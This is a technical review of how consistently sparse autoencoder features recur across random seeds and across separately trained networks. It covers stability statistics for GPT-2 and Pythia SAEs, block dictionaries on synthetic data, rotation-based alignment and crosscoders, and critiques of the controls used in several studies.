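4. Run the full matching procedure on random dictionaries of the same size, both isotropic and matched to the covariance of the activations.
5. For scores based on codes or interventions, add SAEs with frozen random decoders and shuffle the matches between trained latents.
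6. Train dictionaries on an untrained network as well, to see how much agreement appears before the network has learned anything.
7. If the network itself changes between runs, for example through fine-tuning, also retrain the dictionary on the unchanged network with the same recipe. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* uses this to measure how far features move because of retraining alone.
8. Report the raw score, the chance level and the number of runs, with an interval from resampling whole runs.

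## Evidence from retraining the dictionary on the same network

When only the dictionary seed changes, any disagreement comes from dictionary training. In the largest experiment of this kind, Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often single latents recur across 96 runs. They also argue that the latents that do not recur lie in a subspace that does recur. The measurement is convincing, but the argument about subspaces is only partly supported, and there is very little evidence about small multi-dimensional features.

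### How often a latent returns

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token, on 1 billion tokens. They fed the data to every run in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. They then picked one run as an anchor and estimated a reappearance probability for each of its latents:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{ \max_j \cos\big(e_i, e_j^{(s)}\big) \ge 0.7 \Big\},$$

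where $e_i$ is the latent's decoder direction and $e_j^{(s)}$ runs over the decoder directions of run $s$. They call a latent stable if $\hat p_i$ is at least 0.95, which means a match in at least 91 of the 95 other runs. It is unstable if $\hat p_i$ is at most 0.05, or at most 4 matches.

The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. About 52% of latents were stable, 10% were unstable, and the remaining 38% fell in between. This is closer to three quarters of the latents always returning and the rest never returning than to every latent returning in three runs out of four. Another comparison from the same work gives 45% stable and 8% unstable for what appears to be the same set-up, so differences of a few points should carry little weight.

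The shares depend strongly on how the SAE enforces sparsity. HierarchicalTopK, in the table below, trains one SAE to work at several values of $k$.

| SAE on GPT-2, layer 7 | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
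| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |

Gerasimov and colleagues describe a trade-off between stability and reconstruction, but worse reconstruction can't fully explain why the other methods are more stable than TopK. JumpReLU with 93 active latents per token explains as much variance as TopK with 80, and has a third as many unstable latents. The L1-trained SAE with 91 active latents explains about as much variance as TopK with 32 and has a ninth as many unstable latents, though it uses almost three times as many latents per token.

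Part of the instability seems to come from a choice that the TopK loss does not determine. Delisle and Tan matched the 50 most important GPT-2 latents between two runs and removed the dominant direction from both members of each pair. The mean cosine between the remainders was 0.17 under TopK and 0.83 when they added an L1 penalty to the loss. Initializing a single latent along the dominant direction also reduced the instability. The median number of latents tiling that direction fell from 65 to one, and agreement among the top 50 rose from 5.5% to 68%. But the share of variance left unexplained outside the dominant direction rose from 14.9% to 16.5%, so the resulting dictionary was somewhat worse.

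More training increases agreement between runs, but with diminishing returns. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the amount of data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off near 8%, while the stable share kept rising slowly. Using a stricter cosine threshold of 0.9, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) also found that agreement between seeds rises with the training budget, reaching 19.8% after 200 million activations. SAEs of the same width trained for many passes over just 12,288 activations shared almost no latents. A low match rate may therefore reflect only short training or too little data.

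The shared data order is a weakness of the 96-run experiment. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* includes a pair of SAEs with the same starting weights and different data orders, and their overlap at 0.9 fell to 30% by the end of training. Data order alone can therefore produce quite different dictionaries. Lim and colleagues also kept the order fixed, and they think this probably made their seeds easier to match. Reruns that reshuffle the data would probably agree less than the 96 runs did.

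Dictionary width has no consistent effect on how many latents recur across seeds. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of latents with a match in another seed fell from 92% with 512 latents to 87% with 4,096 and 55% with 32,768, although the widest SAE also had twice as many active latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same trend at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, where the unstable share rose from 6% to 47% as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents. But at layer 4 of GPT-2, the same increase in width lowered the unstable share from 22% to 9%.

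All these figures come from comparing directions. When Li compared the effects of ablating latents in vision models, fewer latents recurred across SAEs. Of the 640 latents sampled in each of three settings, 50 (8%), 211 (33%) and 368 (58%) had a match with nearly the same effect in all four other SAEs.

### What the unstable latents contribute

No single run could be trusted as a description of the network if the dictionary's reconstructions depended mostly on unstable latents, so Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effect of setting random groups of stable or unstable latents to zero. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones. By these averages, the removed unstable latents fired about 1.6 times as often in total as the removed stable ones. Removing them still lowered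 the explained variance only slightly, while removing the smaller stable group lowered it a lot. The results were similar when they put the reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token.

This shows that unstable latents matter less as they stand, but that may be partly because they add shorter vectors. Stable latents reach high activations more often, and the test did not match the two groups on activation strength.

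The automatically generated descriptions of the two groups also differ. Among latents whose descriptions predicted their firing well, the word "substring" appears in 39% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appears in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. Typical unstable latents respond to words starting with "Tor" or "Whit", while typical stable ones respond to reflexive pronouns or constructions like "so as to". GPT-5 could tell which group a latent came from in 88 of 100 cases using only the description.

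Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized new SAEs with the latents that recurred most. After further training on only about 2 million tokens, these SAEs explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. But some latents drifted during that training towards directions that rarely recur, which suggests that these unstable directions still help reconstruction.

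Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs in the same way on a GPT-2 with random weights. Over a wide range of cosine thresholds, the share of stable latents fell sharply and most latents were unstable. The agreement on the trained GPT-2 therefore depends on what the network has learned and doesn't come from SAE training alone. Descriptions of latents from the random network could still score highly, so a plausible description can't replace a comparison with a random network.

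### Do the unstable latents share a subspace?

Gerasimov and colleagues collected the decoder directions of the unstable latents in each run as the columns of a matrix and asked how many dimensions they fill. They used the effective rank, computed from the singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ of that matrix:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

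If $m$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is $m$. Larger sets of directions tend to have a higher effective rank, so the comparison used sets of equal size.

| Latents | Effective rank as a share of 768 | In dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| $\hat p \le 0.01$ | 0.587 | 451 |
| $\hat p \le 0.05$ | 0.649 | 498 |
| $\hat p \ge 0.95$ | 0.808 | 621 |
| $\hat p \ge 0.99$ | 0.804 | 617 |

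The unstable directions have lower rank than the stable ones, but they still span 450 to 500 dimensions, well over half of GPT-2's activation space.

To test whether this space recurs across runs, they used the directed score described earlier, which projects the unstable directions from one run onto the $r$ strongest singular directions of those from another. For every $r$, the score between runs was close to the score within a run. They conclude that much of the seed dependence comes from different choices of basis within a shared region.

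This score would average $r/768$ by chance, which is 0.59 for $r = 450$ and 0.65 for $r = 500$. Gerasimov and colleagues show a random baseline for their synthetic data but not beside their GPT-2 curves.

The missing line probably doesn't overturn the result. The strongest $r$ singular directions always capture at least $r/768$ of their own set, and usually more. If the score between runs is nearly as high as the score within a run, it must also exceed $r/768$ by nearly as much. But the gap between chance and perfect agreement is small. If the unstable directions filled 450 dimensions evenly, then at $r = 100$ a run's strongest directions would capture 0.22 of its own set, and an unrelated subspace would capture 0.13. Two curves that look close on a scale from 0 to 1 could therefore differ by a large part of that gap.

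A more serious problem is that $r/768$ is an isotropic baseline, while the activations vary more in some directions than in others. This uneven variance could by itself give the decoder directions of different runs similar singular directions. A better control would replace the first run's unstable latents with as many of its stable ones, or with the leading principal components of the activations. If these captured as much of the second run's unstable set as the unstable latents did, the shared subspace would not be specific to unstable latents.

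Another of their results partly fills this gap by comparing unstable latents with all the others. They trained a linear classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions in one run, then applied it to another. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.67 to 0.73 depending on the cut-off for "unstable", and was almost as high on the new run as on the original. Labelling every latent unstable would score about 0.2 at most. Unstable latents therefore tend to lie in the same part of activation space in every run, and this part differs from where the other latents lie.

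### One large span or many small features

Two runs can share a 450-dimensional region even if the features they find within it are completely different. Run A has about 1,600 unstable latents. Suppose they form 800 planes within the region, and run B's latents form 800 unrelated planes there. The two sets of latents would have the same overall span, so the curves would match perfectly, but a plane from run A and a plane from run B would have an expected overlap of only 2/450, or about 0.004.

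The large-span result is compatible with at least three explanations. The region may contain many small multi-dimensional features, which each run finds and describes with its own axes. It may contain one-dimensional features that are too rare or too weak for an SAE to find reliably. The descriptions fit this second explanation fairly well, since a latent for words starting with "Tor" looks more like a rare one-dimensional feature than like one axis of a plane. Or the region may have no sparse structure at all, in which case any set of directions would describe it about equally well. Only if the first explanation is right do the unstable latents describe features that both runs found.

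Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic model to show that a shared subspace can produce unstable latents. The model has 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, of which 80 are unrestricted and 20 lie in one plane. Each data point is the sum of eight directions. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 unrestricted directions almost perfectly from every seed. The 20 directions in the plane had a reappearance probability of about 0.25, but the span of their corresponding latents still agreed across seeds clearly better than chance.

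Rotation inside the plane does not fully explain this number. Two random directions in a plane lie within 46 degrees of each other about 25% of the time, so we would expect a rate of 0.25 if the other run had a single latent in the plane. If it had 20 latents spread at random around the plane, nearly every direction would have a match at 0.7. The SAEs probably placed few latents in the plane, or learned latents that point partly out of it. The model's shared subspace is also much smaller than GPT-2's, taking up 2 of 32 dimensions instead of 450 of 768. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the model demonstrates a possible mechanism but does not prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

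A shared subspace could also make latents look more stable than they are, if a nearby direction in the other run passes the threshold by accident. The firing correlations that Lim and colleagues measured are evidence against this. Accidental matches should be easiest in the most crowded tenth of the dictionary, but the correlation between matched latents there was 0.95, compared with 0.87 in the most isolated tenth. This test doesn't cover the unstable latents, which have no matches.

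### Pairing blocks between two dictionaries

To find out whether small features recur, one has to compare them one at a time, and for that each block in run A needs a partner in run B. The procedure resembles the matching of single latents, with subspaces in place of directions:

1. Compute an orthonormal basis for the occupied span of every block, on the same tokens and with the same variance threshold in both runs.
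2. For every pair of blocks, with bases $U$ and $V$ and dimensions $p$ and $q$, compute $\lVert U^\top V \rVert_F^2 / \max(p, q)$. This is the smaller of the two shares from the section on principal angles, so a wide block gets no credit for merely containing a narrow one.
3. Choose a threshold $\tau$ by running the whole procedure on random dictionaries. Subtract $\tau$ from every score and replace negative results with zero.
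4. Use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one assignment with the largest total. Any pair that contributes zero counts as unmatched.

The computation is manageable. For two dictionaries with 4,096 blocks of width 6, step 2 multiplies two stacked matrices once, which gives about 600 million cosines. Summing their squares over 6 × 6 tiles gives the 17 million block scores.

Without step 3, the algorithm would give every block a partner, even when the match is poor. In the example below, A1 and B3 each have three dimensions, and run B has split A1 into a two-dimensional block, B1, and a one-dimensional block, B2.

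| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| A2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| A3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The best complete assignment pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B3, and A3 with B2, although A3 and B2 have nothing in common. Setting $\tau = 0.5$ correctly leaves A3 unmatched, since it has no counterpart in run B, but it also wrongly leaves B2 unmatched, even though B2 is the missing third of A1.

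Detecting splits therefore takes another step. For each block in run A, one can collect the blocks in run B that lie mostly inside it and compare the span of their union with the block. B1 and B2 both lie entirely inside A1, and the span of their union has an overlap of 1 with it. Repeating the step with the runs swapped finds merges, where one block in run B covers two features that are separate in run A.

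This step fails if both runs split the feature in different ways. Take a four-dimensional feature with axes $e_1$ to $e_4$. Run A has one block for $e_1$ and $e_2$ and another for $e_3$ and $e_4$. Run B has the blocks

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(e_1 + e_3),\ \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(e_2 + e_4) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(e_1 - e_3),\ \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(e_2 - e_4).$$

Every block in run A meets every block in run B at two angles of 45 degrees, so all four scores are 0.5 and no block lies mostly inside another. But together, the blocks in run A span the same space as the blocks in run B. To find such cases, one can link all pairs of blocks with a moderate score, then compare the space spanned by each linked group's run A blocks with the space spanned by its run B blocks.

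Unions also make chance agreement easier. Adding a block to a union never lowers the share of the other run's feature that it captures. Each added random dimension raises this share by $1/d$ on average, and searching for the best combination raises it further, so the baseline has to include the same search. It also helps to require each added block to lie mostly inside the feature, because otherwise the union could grow until it fills the whole activation space.

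The last step is to check the union on data. If B1 and B2 together represent A1, the sum of their contributions should be close to A1's contribution on the tokens where A1 fires. Two blocks may jointly span the right space but rarely fire together, in which case run B reconstructs only part of the feature on most of those tokens.

Matching a single latent to several partners instead of one has helped little. Li summed as many as eight latents from the second SAE, choosing each one to bring the sum closer to the original latent's contribution. The number of pairs that passed the ablation test in the three settings was 304, 1,058 and 1,795 with these sums, compared with 304, 1,057 and 1,790 with the single best match. The sums used each latent at full strength, so they could represent a latent divided into parts but not one whose direction the second SAE had rotated.

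Matching methods have no standard test yet. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an anonymous benchmark of cross-seed correspondence, then under review at the journal TMLR, but report none of its results. The benchmark compares cosine matching with optimal transport, evaluating each method by ablation and by substituting one latent for another.

### Ten block dictionaries on known features

The best evidence on whether blocks recur comes from synthetic data. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten Grassmannian block dictionaries from different seeds on 300,000 points of the synthetic data described earlier, in which each point is the sum of four of 128 straight or curved features. Each dictionary had 256 blocks of width 3, twice as many blocks as features, with four active at a time to match the number of features in each point.

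Jerpelea and Ananthram matched each feature to the block whose firing correlated best with it. Single blocks recovered segments, spheres, helices and tori well in almost every run, but recovered circles, disks and Swiss rolls (flat sheets rolled into a spiral) well only with some seeds. A mismatch between block width and feature dimension can't be the only cause. Circles and disks leave one of a block's three dimensions unused, but segments leave two unused and still recur reliably, while Swiss rolls use all three and recur less reliably.

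They also counted how many blocks it took to explain 80% of a feature's variance. In each run, a feature needed one block, two blocks, or more than eight, and they treated more than eight as a failure. Every feature fitted into a single block in at least one of the ten runs, so a block can learn any of these shapes. Whether a feature splits across blocks seems to depend on chance differences between training runs.

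Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 pairs of nearly orthogonal blocks through training to see how each pair came to split a single feature. Around the third epoch (pass through the data), both blocks in a pair began to specialise in the same feature, and their overlap rose to about twice the random level. The blocks then moved apart until they were almost orthogonal. The researchers suggest that this happens because each block is updated only on the points where it fires, which reinforces its differences from the other block. Once each block covers variation that the other misses, dropping either would increase the error. The researchers say that they do not fully understand the process. For instance, the pair would reconstruct the feature best by firing together, but it seldom does so with only four blocks active.

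This pattern is the worst case for a block-by-block angle score. If only one run splits the feature, as with A1 above, the comparison shows a partial match and a new feature. If both runs split it along different axes, there may be no pair of blocks that scores well, and the comparison may show several new features. In both cases, the two dictionaries span the same space. Comparing the two halves within one run doesn't reveal the split either, because nearly orthogonal blocks look like unrelated features. Their firing is a better clue, since both halves correlate with the same feature.

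Jerpelea and Ananthram compared two seeds by how their blocks fired instead of by angles. Most blocks had one clear partner in the other seed, and the matches were less clear only for features that tend to split. The results were similar on a second dataset in which some features tended to occur together.

Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, changes how the dictionary selects its active blocks:

1. After about 16 epochs of ordinary training, go through the blocks for each data point from the largest norm to the smallest.
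2. Skip a block if its overlap with an already accepted block exceeds 0.1, and record a win for the accepted one. Stop when four blocks have been accepted.
3. If the overlap between two blocks ever exceeds 0.5, exclude the one with fewer wins whenever both compete.

The low threshold also flags pairs of blocks that would later have learned different features, so the early exclusions are reversible. If two blocks do share a feature, the rule alternates between them, and each has to learn the whole feature alone. This raises their overlap above 0.5, a level that blocks do not reach in ordinary training, and one block permanently excludes the other.

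This rule raised the share of well-recovered curved features from 0.77 to 0.90 on the correlated dataset. The gain in agreement between runs should be larger. If a feature is well recovered in a fraction $f$ of runs, two independent runs both recover it with probability $f^2$. Averaged over features, this probability is between 59% and 77% for the ordinary rule and between 81% and 90% for the new one, depending on how much the features differ in difficulty.

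Other types of dictionary can split features too. On synthetic 16-dimensional features, Dalili and Mahdavi needed an average of 1.2 SASA blocks of width 16 per feature over three seeds, so features were sometimes split across blocks even when the block width matched the feature's dimension.

### Small groups in a real model

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of block dictionaries trained from different seeds on a real network. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained block dictionaries on the vision models DINOv3 and CLIP, but they matched blocks between the two models, not between seeds. They also report that most features in these models were spread over several blocks, so they had to ablate quite a few blocks at once to see an effect. If features are split that often, pairing blocks one-to-one could badly underestimate the agreement between seeds on real data.

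The closest available test uses small groups of ordinary latents. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) compares TopK SAEs from three seeds, each with 2,048 latents, on 384-dimensional activations from a model that predicts protein structure. Five latents responded to biologically meaningful sites, four to zinc-binding sites and one to a histidine in a motif found in kinases. All five recurred poorly as single directions, with mean matched cosines between 0.21 and 0.41.

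Jedryszek and Crook asked whether these five latents were axes of a shared subspace. In each seed, they took up to eight latents whose firing correlated most with the target and compared the subspaces spanned by these groups. The mean overlap score was 0.13 for the five latents, compared with 0.36 for control latents that detect a particular amino acid. Latents that had failed an interpretability test scored at least as high as the five.

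An overlap of 0.13 is above the isotropic chance level of 0.02 for two eight-dimensional subspaces, but it is about what they would score if they shared only one direction. If both groups had contained the same plane, the score would have been at least 0.25. This is weak evidence against a shared subspace for these five latents. The controls reached only 0.36 even though amino-acid latents recur fairly often as single directions, which suggests that firing together is an unreliable way to identify which latents belong to a feature. The dictionaries were also unusually dense, with 256 of the 2,048 latents active at once, so many of the correlations may have come from unrelated latents.

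## Evidence from retraining the network itself

The dictionaries in the previous section all come from one copy of a network, so a feature that recurs in all of them could still be an accident of that copy's training. Retraining the network from a new seed tests this, but the two copies don't share an activation space, so their features can't be compared directly.

### Why angles need an alignment first

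The layers of a transformer pass information through a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads the vector through matrices and adds its own output back. If we rotate this vector and adjust all the matrices to match, the network still computes the same function, apart from some details of normalization, but the direction of every feature changes. Two training runs can therefore learn the same features and place them in unrelated directions. If both runs have a weekday circle in a 512-dimensional space, the expected overlap between the two planes is 2/512, or 0.004, the same as for two unrelated planes. If the networks have different widths, the angle between their planes is undefined.

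*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rotation is not completely free. De Varda and colleagues matched each coordinate of one model's residual stream with the most correlated coordinate of another model's, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. Across 12 pairs of models, the average was 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. Two Pythia-160M networks with different seeds scored 0.30, with a similar drop after rotation. The effect was small, but it appeared in every pair and grew during training. De Varda and colleagues suspect it comes from the Adam optimizer, which scales each weight's update separately, so its updates depend on the choice of coordinates. But the best learned rotation scored far higher than the original coordinates, so features still have to be aligned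 before they are compared.

### Three ways to compare two networks

One option is to compare the two networks' codes on shared inputs with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), ignoring directions. For narrow blocks, CCA fits only a few parameters, which makes it the safest choice for a single feature, provided both networks split text into the same tokens.

Another option is to fit a rotation. Let $X_A$ and $X_B$ hold the two networks' centred activations on the same $n$ tokens, one token per row. Procrustes alignment finds

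$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert X_B R - X_A \rVert_F , \qquad R = G H^\top \ \text{ where } \ X_B^\top X_A = G S H^\top$$

is a singular value decomposition. A feature with orthonormal basis $U_B$ in network B then has the basis $R^\top U_B$ in network A's coordinates, and its principal angles with a feature of network A are meaningful. The tokens for the comparison should be different from those for the fit.

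A more flexible map makes a good fit easier to get and less informative.

| Map from B to A | Adjustable numbers for $d = 512$ | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering of coordinates | None, only a choice of order | Angles, lengths and individual axes |
| Rotation or reflection | 130,816 | Angles and lengths |
| Affine map (any matrix plus an offset) | 262,656 | Lines and planes, but not angles |

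*Contravariance Theory* (2026) calls agreement up to an affine map weak alignment, and agreement of individual axes up to rescaling strong alignment. Affine maps can also connect networks of different widths. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used them to transfer SAEs from smaller to larger models of the same family. Starting from a transferred SAE halved the computation needed to train the larger model's SAE, but this doesn't show that a feature has the same shape in both networks.

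The remaining option is to train one dictionary on both networks. A crosscoder, in the form that *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) gives, computes a single code from both activations and decodes it separately for each network:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^A x^A + W_{\text{enc}}^B x^B + b\big), \qquad \hat{x}^A = W_{\text{dec}}^A f + b^A, \quad \hat{x}^B = W_{\text{dec}}^B f + b^B .$$

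When several networks share one set of latents, each latent has a decoder direction in every network, so the researcher doesn't have to match latents between networks. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trains one SAE that can take in activations from any of several models, and *SPARC* learns a single set of latents across vision models and models that combine images with text.

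Joint training makes shared features easy to find, but it is weak evidence that they exist, because the shared code is part of the design. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses a fixed random projection to bring the models to a common width without aligning them, then adds a term to the training loss that pulls them together. The sparsity rule also matters. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B, including pairs from different layers and from different stages of training. The versions with TopK or a joint penalty on both inputs never produced a latent exclusive to one input, so a count of shared features from such a crosscoder is little evidence about the networks.

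Blocks add another problem because they can make unrelated features look shared. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained a block crosscoder on synthetic data with 64 shared features and 32 exclusive to each side, and it often put a feature of A and an unrelated feature of B into the same block. An ordinary latent can hardly do this, since one number drives both decoders. But a block of width 3 has three numbers, so A's decoder can use two of them for a circle while B's uses the third for a line. Computing the canonical correlations between the block's two contributions should expose such cases.

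Their remedy is to reserve some blocks for each network in advance. On the vision models DINOv3 and CLIP, they set aside 4,096 shared blocks and 2,048 for each model. They then searched the crosscoder for the blocks of separately trained dictionaries, and found 82% of DINO's and 53% of CLIP's. Of the DINO blocks they found, 73% were in the DINO-only pool. Yet when they had matched the two separate dictionaries directly, using the blocks' firing, they found few blocks private to one model. The two results are hard to reconcile, and the choice of pool sizes probably affects the crosscoder result.

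### The universality claim before and after SAEs

Researchers studied whether networks converge on the same features before they used SAEs. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues matched neurons between image classifiers trained from different random initializations. Only some neurons had clear matches. They also found small groups of neurons that spanned the same subspace in several networks, even though the individual neurons differed. Gerasimov and colleagues later proposed a similar pattern for SAE latents.

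In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) looked for groups of neurons in two networks whose activations span the same space, and found less agreement than people generally expected. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) hypothesized in *Zoom In* that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 networks trained from different seeds and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons fired consistently on the same inputs across networks.

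Low agreement between neurons does not rule out agreement between features, since a feature can be spread over many neurons. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore compared SAE latents. Their networks differ in more than the seed. They include Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, two generations of Gemma, and two versions of Llama 3. The procedure has four steps:

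1. Run the same text through both models and pair each latent of one SAE with the latent of the other whose activation correlates most with it.
2. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose five strongest tokens have no keyword in common.
3. Discard pairs in which several latents chose the same partner. Usually about 20% of the pairs are left.
4. Put the decoder directions of the remaining pairs into two matrices, one row per latent, and compute SVCCA.

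This use of SVCCA replaces inputs with latents. The score measures whether the decoder directions are arranged similarly in both models, regardless of the coordinates. Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs to get a baseline.

| Comparison | SVCCA | Shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version, layer 12 | 0.84 | 0.008 |
| Gemma-2-2B layer 11, Gemma-2-9B layer 21 | 0.70 | 0.009 |
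| Pythia-70m layer 3, Pythia-160m layer 5: 228 latents for time | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| The same layers: 24 latents for emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-1-2B layer 12, Gemma-2-2B layer 14: 21 latents for countries | 0.39 | 0.17 |

All of these were statistically significant except the last ($p = 0.07$). The pairing uses activations and the score uses decoder directions, so the result is not circular. It is good evidence that latents that fire together also have related positions in the two spaces.

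The shuffled scores suggest that each SVCCA value is computed from about one direction per model. For unrelated data, the absolute value of a single correlation over $n$ pairs averages about $0.8/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.05 for 228 pairs and 0.17 for 24. The average of two canonical correlations would be about 0.08 and 0.24. The reported baselines of 0.05 and 0.15 fit one correlation, not two. A score of 0.70 may therefore reflect agreement only along the strongest axis of variation among the paired directions, without measuring agreement along the others.

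Representational similarity analysis (RSA) also supports this. It computes the distances between all pairs of latents within each model, then correlates the two sets of distances. The correlation was 0.195 for the two Gemma-2 models, compared with 0.0004 for shuffled pairs. The similarity is clearly above chance, but the two arrangements of latents are far from matching.

The filters also limit the claim. Lan and colleagues report that removing the punctuation pairs raised the scores considerably, and the comparison between the Llama models kept only 7% of pairs and still reached just 0.3. The scores also depend on the quality of the SAEs. Two SAEs trained on the same Pythia-70m with different seeds, each on 100 million tokens, scored 0.376 on average at matching layers, which is lower than the score between two different Gemma models. Comparing scores therefore can't show which pairs of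 networks are more similar unless the SAEs are equally good.

### Nine Pythia networks and one rotation per pair

McCann's study changes only the training run. EleutherAI has published nine Pythia-70m networks with different seeds, and McCann compared one, the anchor, with each of the other eight at seven points in the residual stream. The anchor's SAE failed on the other networks' activations but recovered after a rotation. The table also shows how well individual latents recovered, measured by the correlation between a latent's activations on the anchor and on the other network for the same tokens. The ranges cover the seven points.

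| | Without rotation | With fitted rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Mean correlation of a latent's activations | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Latents with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

The second and third rows are less impressive than the first. After the rotation, the SAE reconstructs the other network's activations well, but at more than half of the seven points, most of its latents don't fire on the same tokens to the same degree. McCann acknowledges that a rotation leaves part of the difference unexplained.

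Even a single network drifts in this way during training. Between step 3,000 and step 143,000 of one Pythia run, the fitted rotation moved a typical direction by about 44 degrees. An SAE trained on one checkpoint had an explained variance of −0.86 on the other, which rose to 0.73 after the rotation. In the LessWrong post *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann calls this the most dubious part of the work because it covers only one layer and one pair of checkpoints.

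#### Are the rotations uniformly random?

McCann also argues that the fitted rotations are indistinguishable from uniformly random ones. The evidence is weaker than it looks. The first test measures the distance between $R$ and the identity matrix, which averaged 31.99 where a random rotation would give about 32.00. But

$$\lVert R - I \rVert_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R),$$

so the test shows only that the trace of $R$ is close to zero. The other main test compares the eigenvalues of $R$ with those of random rotations and finds no difference ($p \approx 1.000$). A matrix that merely moves every coordinate one place along has trace zero and evenly spread eigenvalues, so it would pass both tests, although it leaves every axis intact. McCann rules out that particular case separately, by showing that the nearest reordering of coordinates is no closer to $R$ than chance would predict.

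The $p$-value of 1.000 adds little because the test assumes independent values, and the eigenvalues of a random rotation are spaced much more evenly than independent values would be. The tests do exclude any large structure, such as a rotation that mostly reorders axes. They would miss a slight preference for the original axes, like the one de Varda and colleagues measured in Pythia networks.

#### Decoder cosines that should not exist

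One result is hard to reconcile with the rest. McCann also trained a separate SAE on each of the nine networks and matched their decoder directions without any rotation. The mean best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93, and at the intermediate layers at least 99% of latents had a match above 0.5. If the spaces differ by random rotations, these cosines should be at chance, which is about 0.16 for the best match between an unrelated direction and 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions.

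An SAE's encoder and decoder act in the same space, so McCann's explanation that the decoders align while the encoders read from a rotated frame doesn't work. The decoder has to rebuild the activations from its own directions, so if the activations rotate, directions that fit them must rotate too. The networks' weights can't be the cause either, since the nine Pythia networks share none.

The decoders may match closely because all the SAEs began with the same random decoder and moved only a little during training. In that case they would match whatever the networks had learned. Good reconstruction is not evidence against this, since SAEs with frozen random decoders also reconstruct well. The small amount of training data is consistent with little movement, since the SAEs were trained on 65,536 tokens (256 sequences of 256 tokens), compared with the 8 billion that Paulo and Belrose used. However,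 neither McCann's paper nor the LessWrong post states how the SAEs were initialized or whether they shared a seed, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

The cosine of 0.9 is not evidence for universality until we know whether it comes from real shared features or from a shared start. Measuring the cosines between the SAEs before training would show a shared start directly. A second test is to apply the fitted rotation to one decoder before matching. Cosines between real shared features should then rise from chance to a high value, while cosines left over from a shared start should fall from 0.9 to about 0.16.

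Decoder cosine between models is also not the usual measure of universality, though McCann's post presents it as such. Lan and colleagues paired latents across models by their activations, although the post lists them among those reporting decoder cosines between models. They report a decoder cosine of 0.9 only for two SAEs on the same small network.

### What a fitted rotation can prove

A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable numbers, which raises the suspicion that it could align anything. With enough tokens it can't. For unrelated activations with equal variance in every direction, the best rotation produces a correlation between the two sets of only about

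$$0.85\sqrt{d/n} .$$

This is 0.42 for 2,048 tokens and 0.075 for 65,536. McCann does not mention held-out tokens for the fit, which would be a serious flaw with a small sample but a minor one if the Pythia fits used all 65,536 tokens. Tokens from the same sequence are not independent, however, so the effective sample is smaller than the token count.

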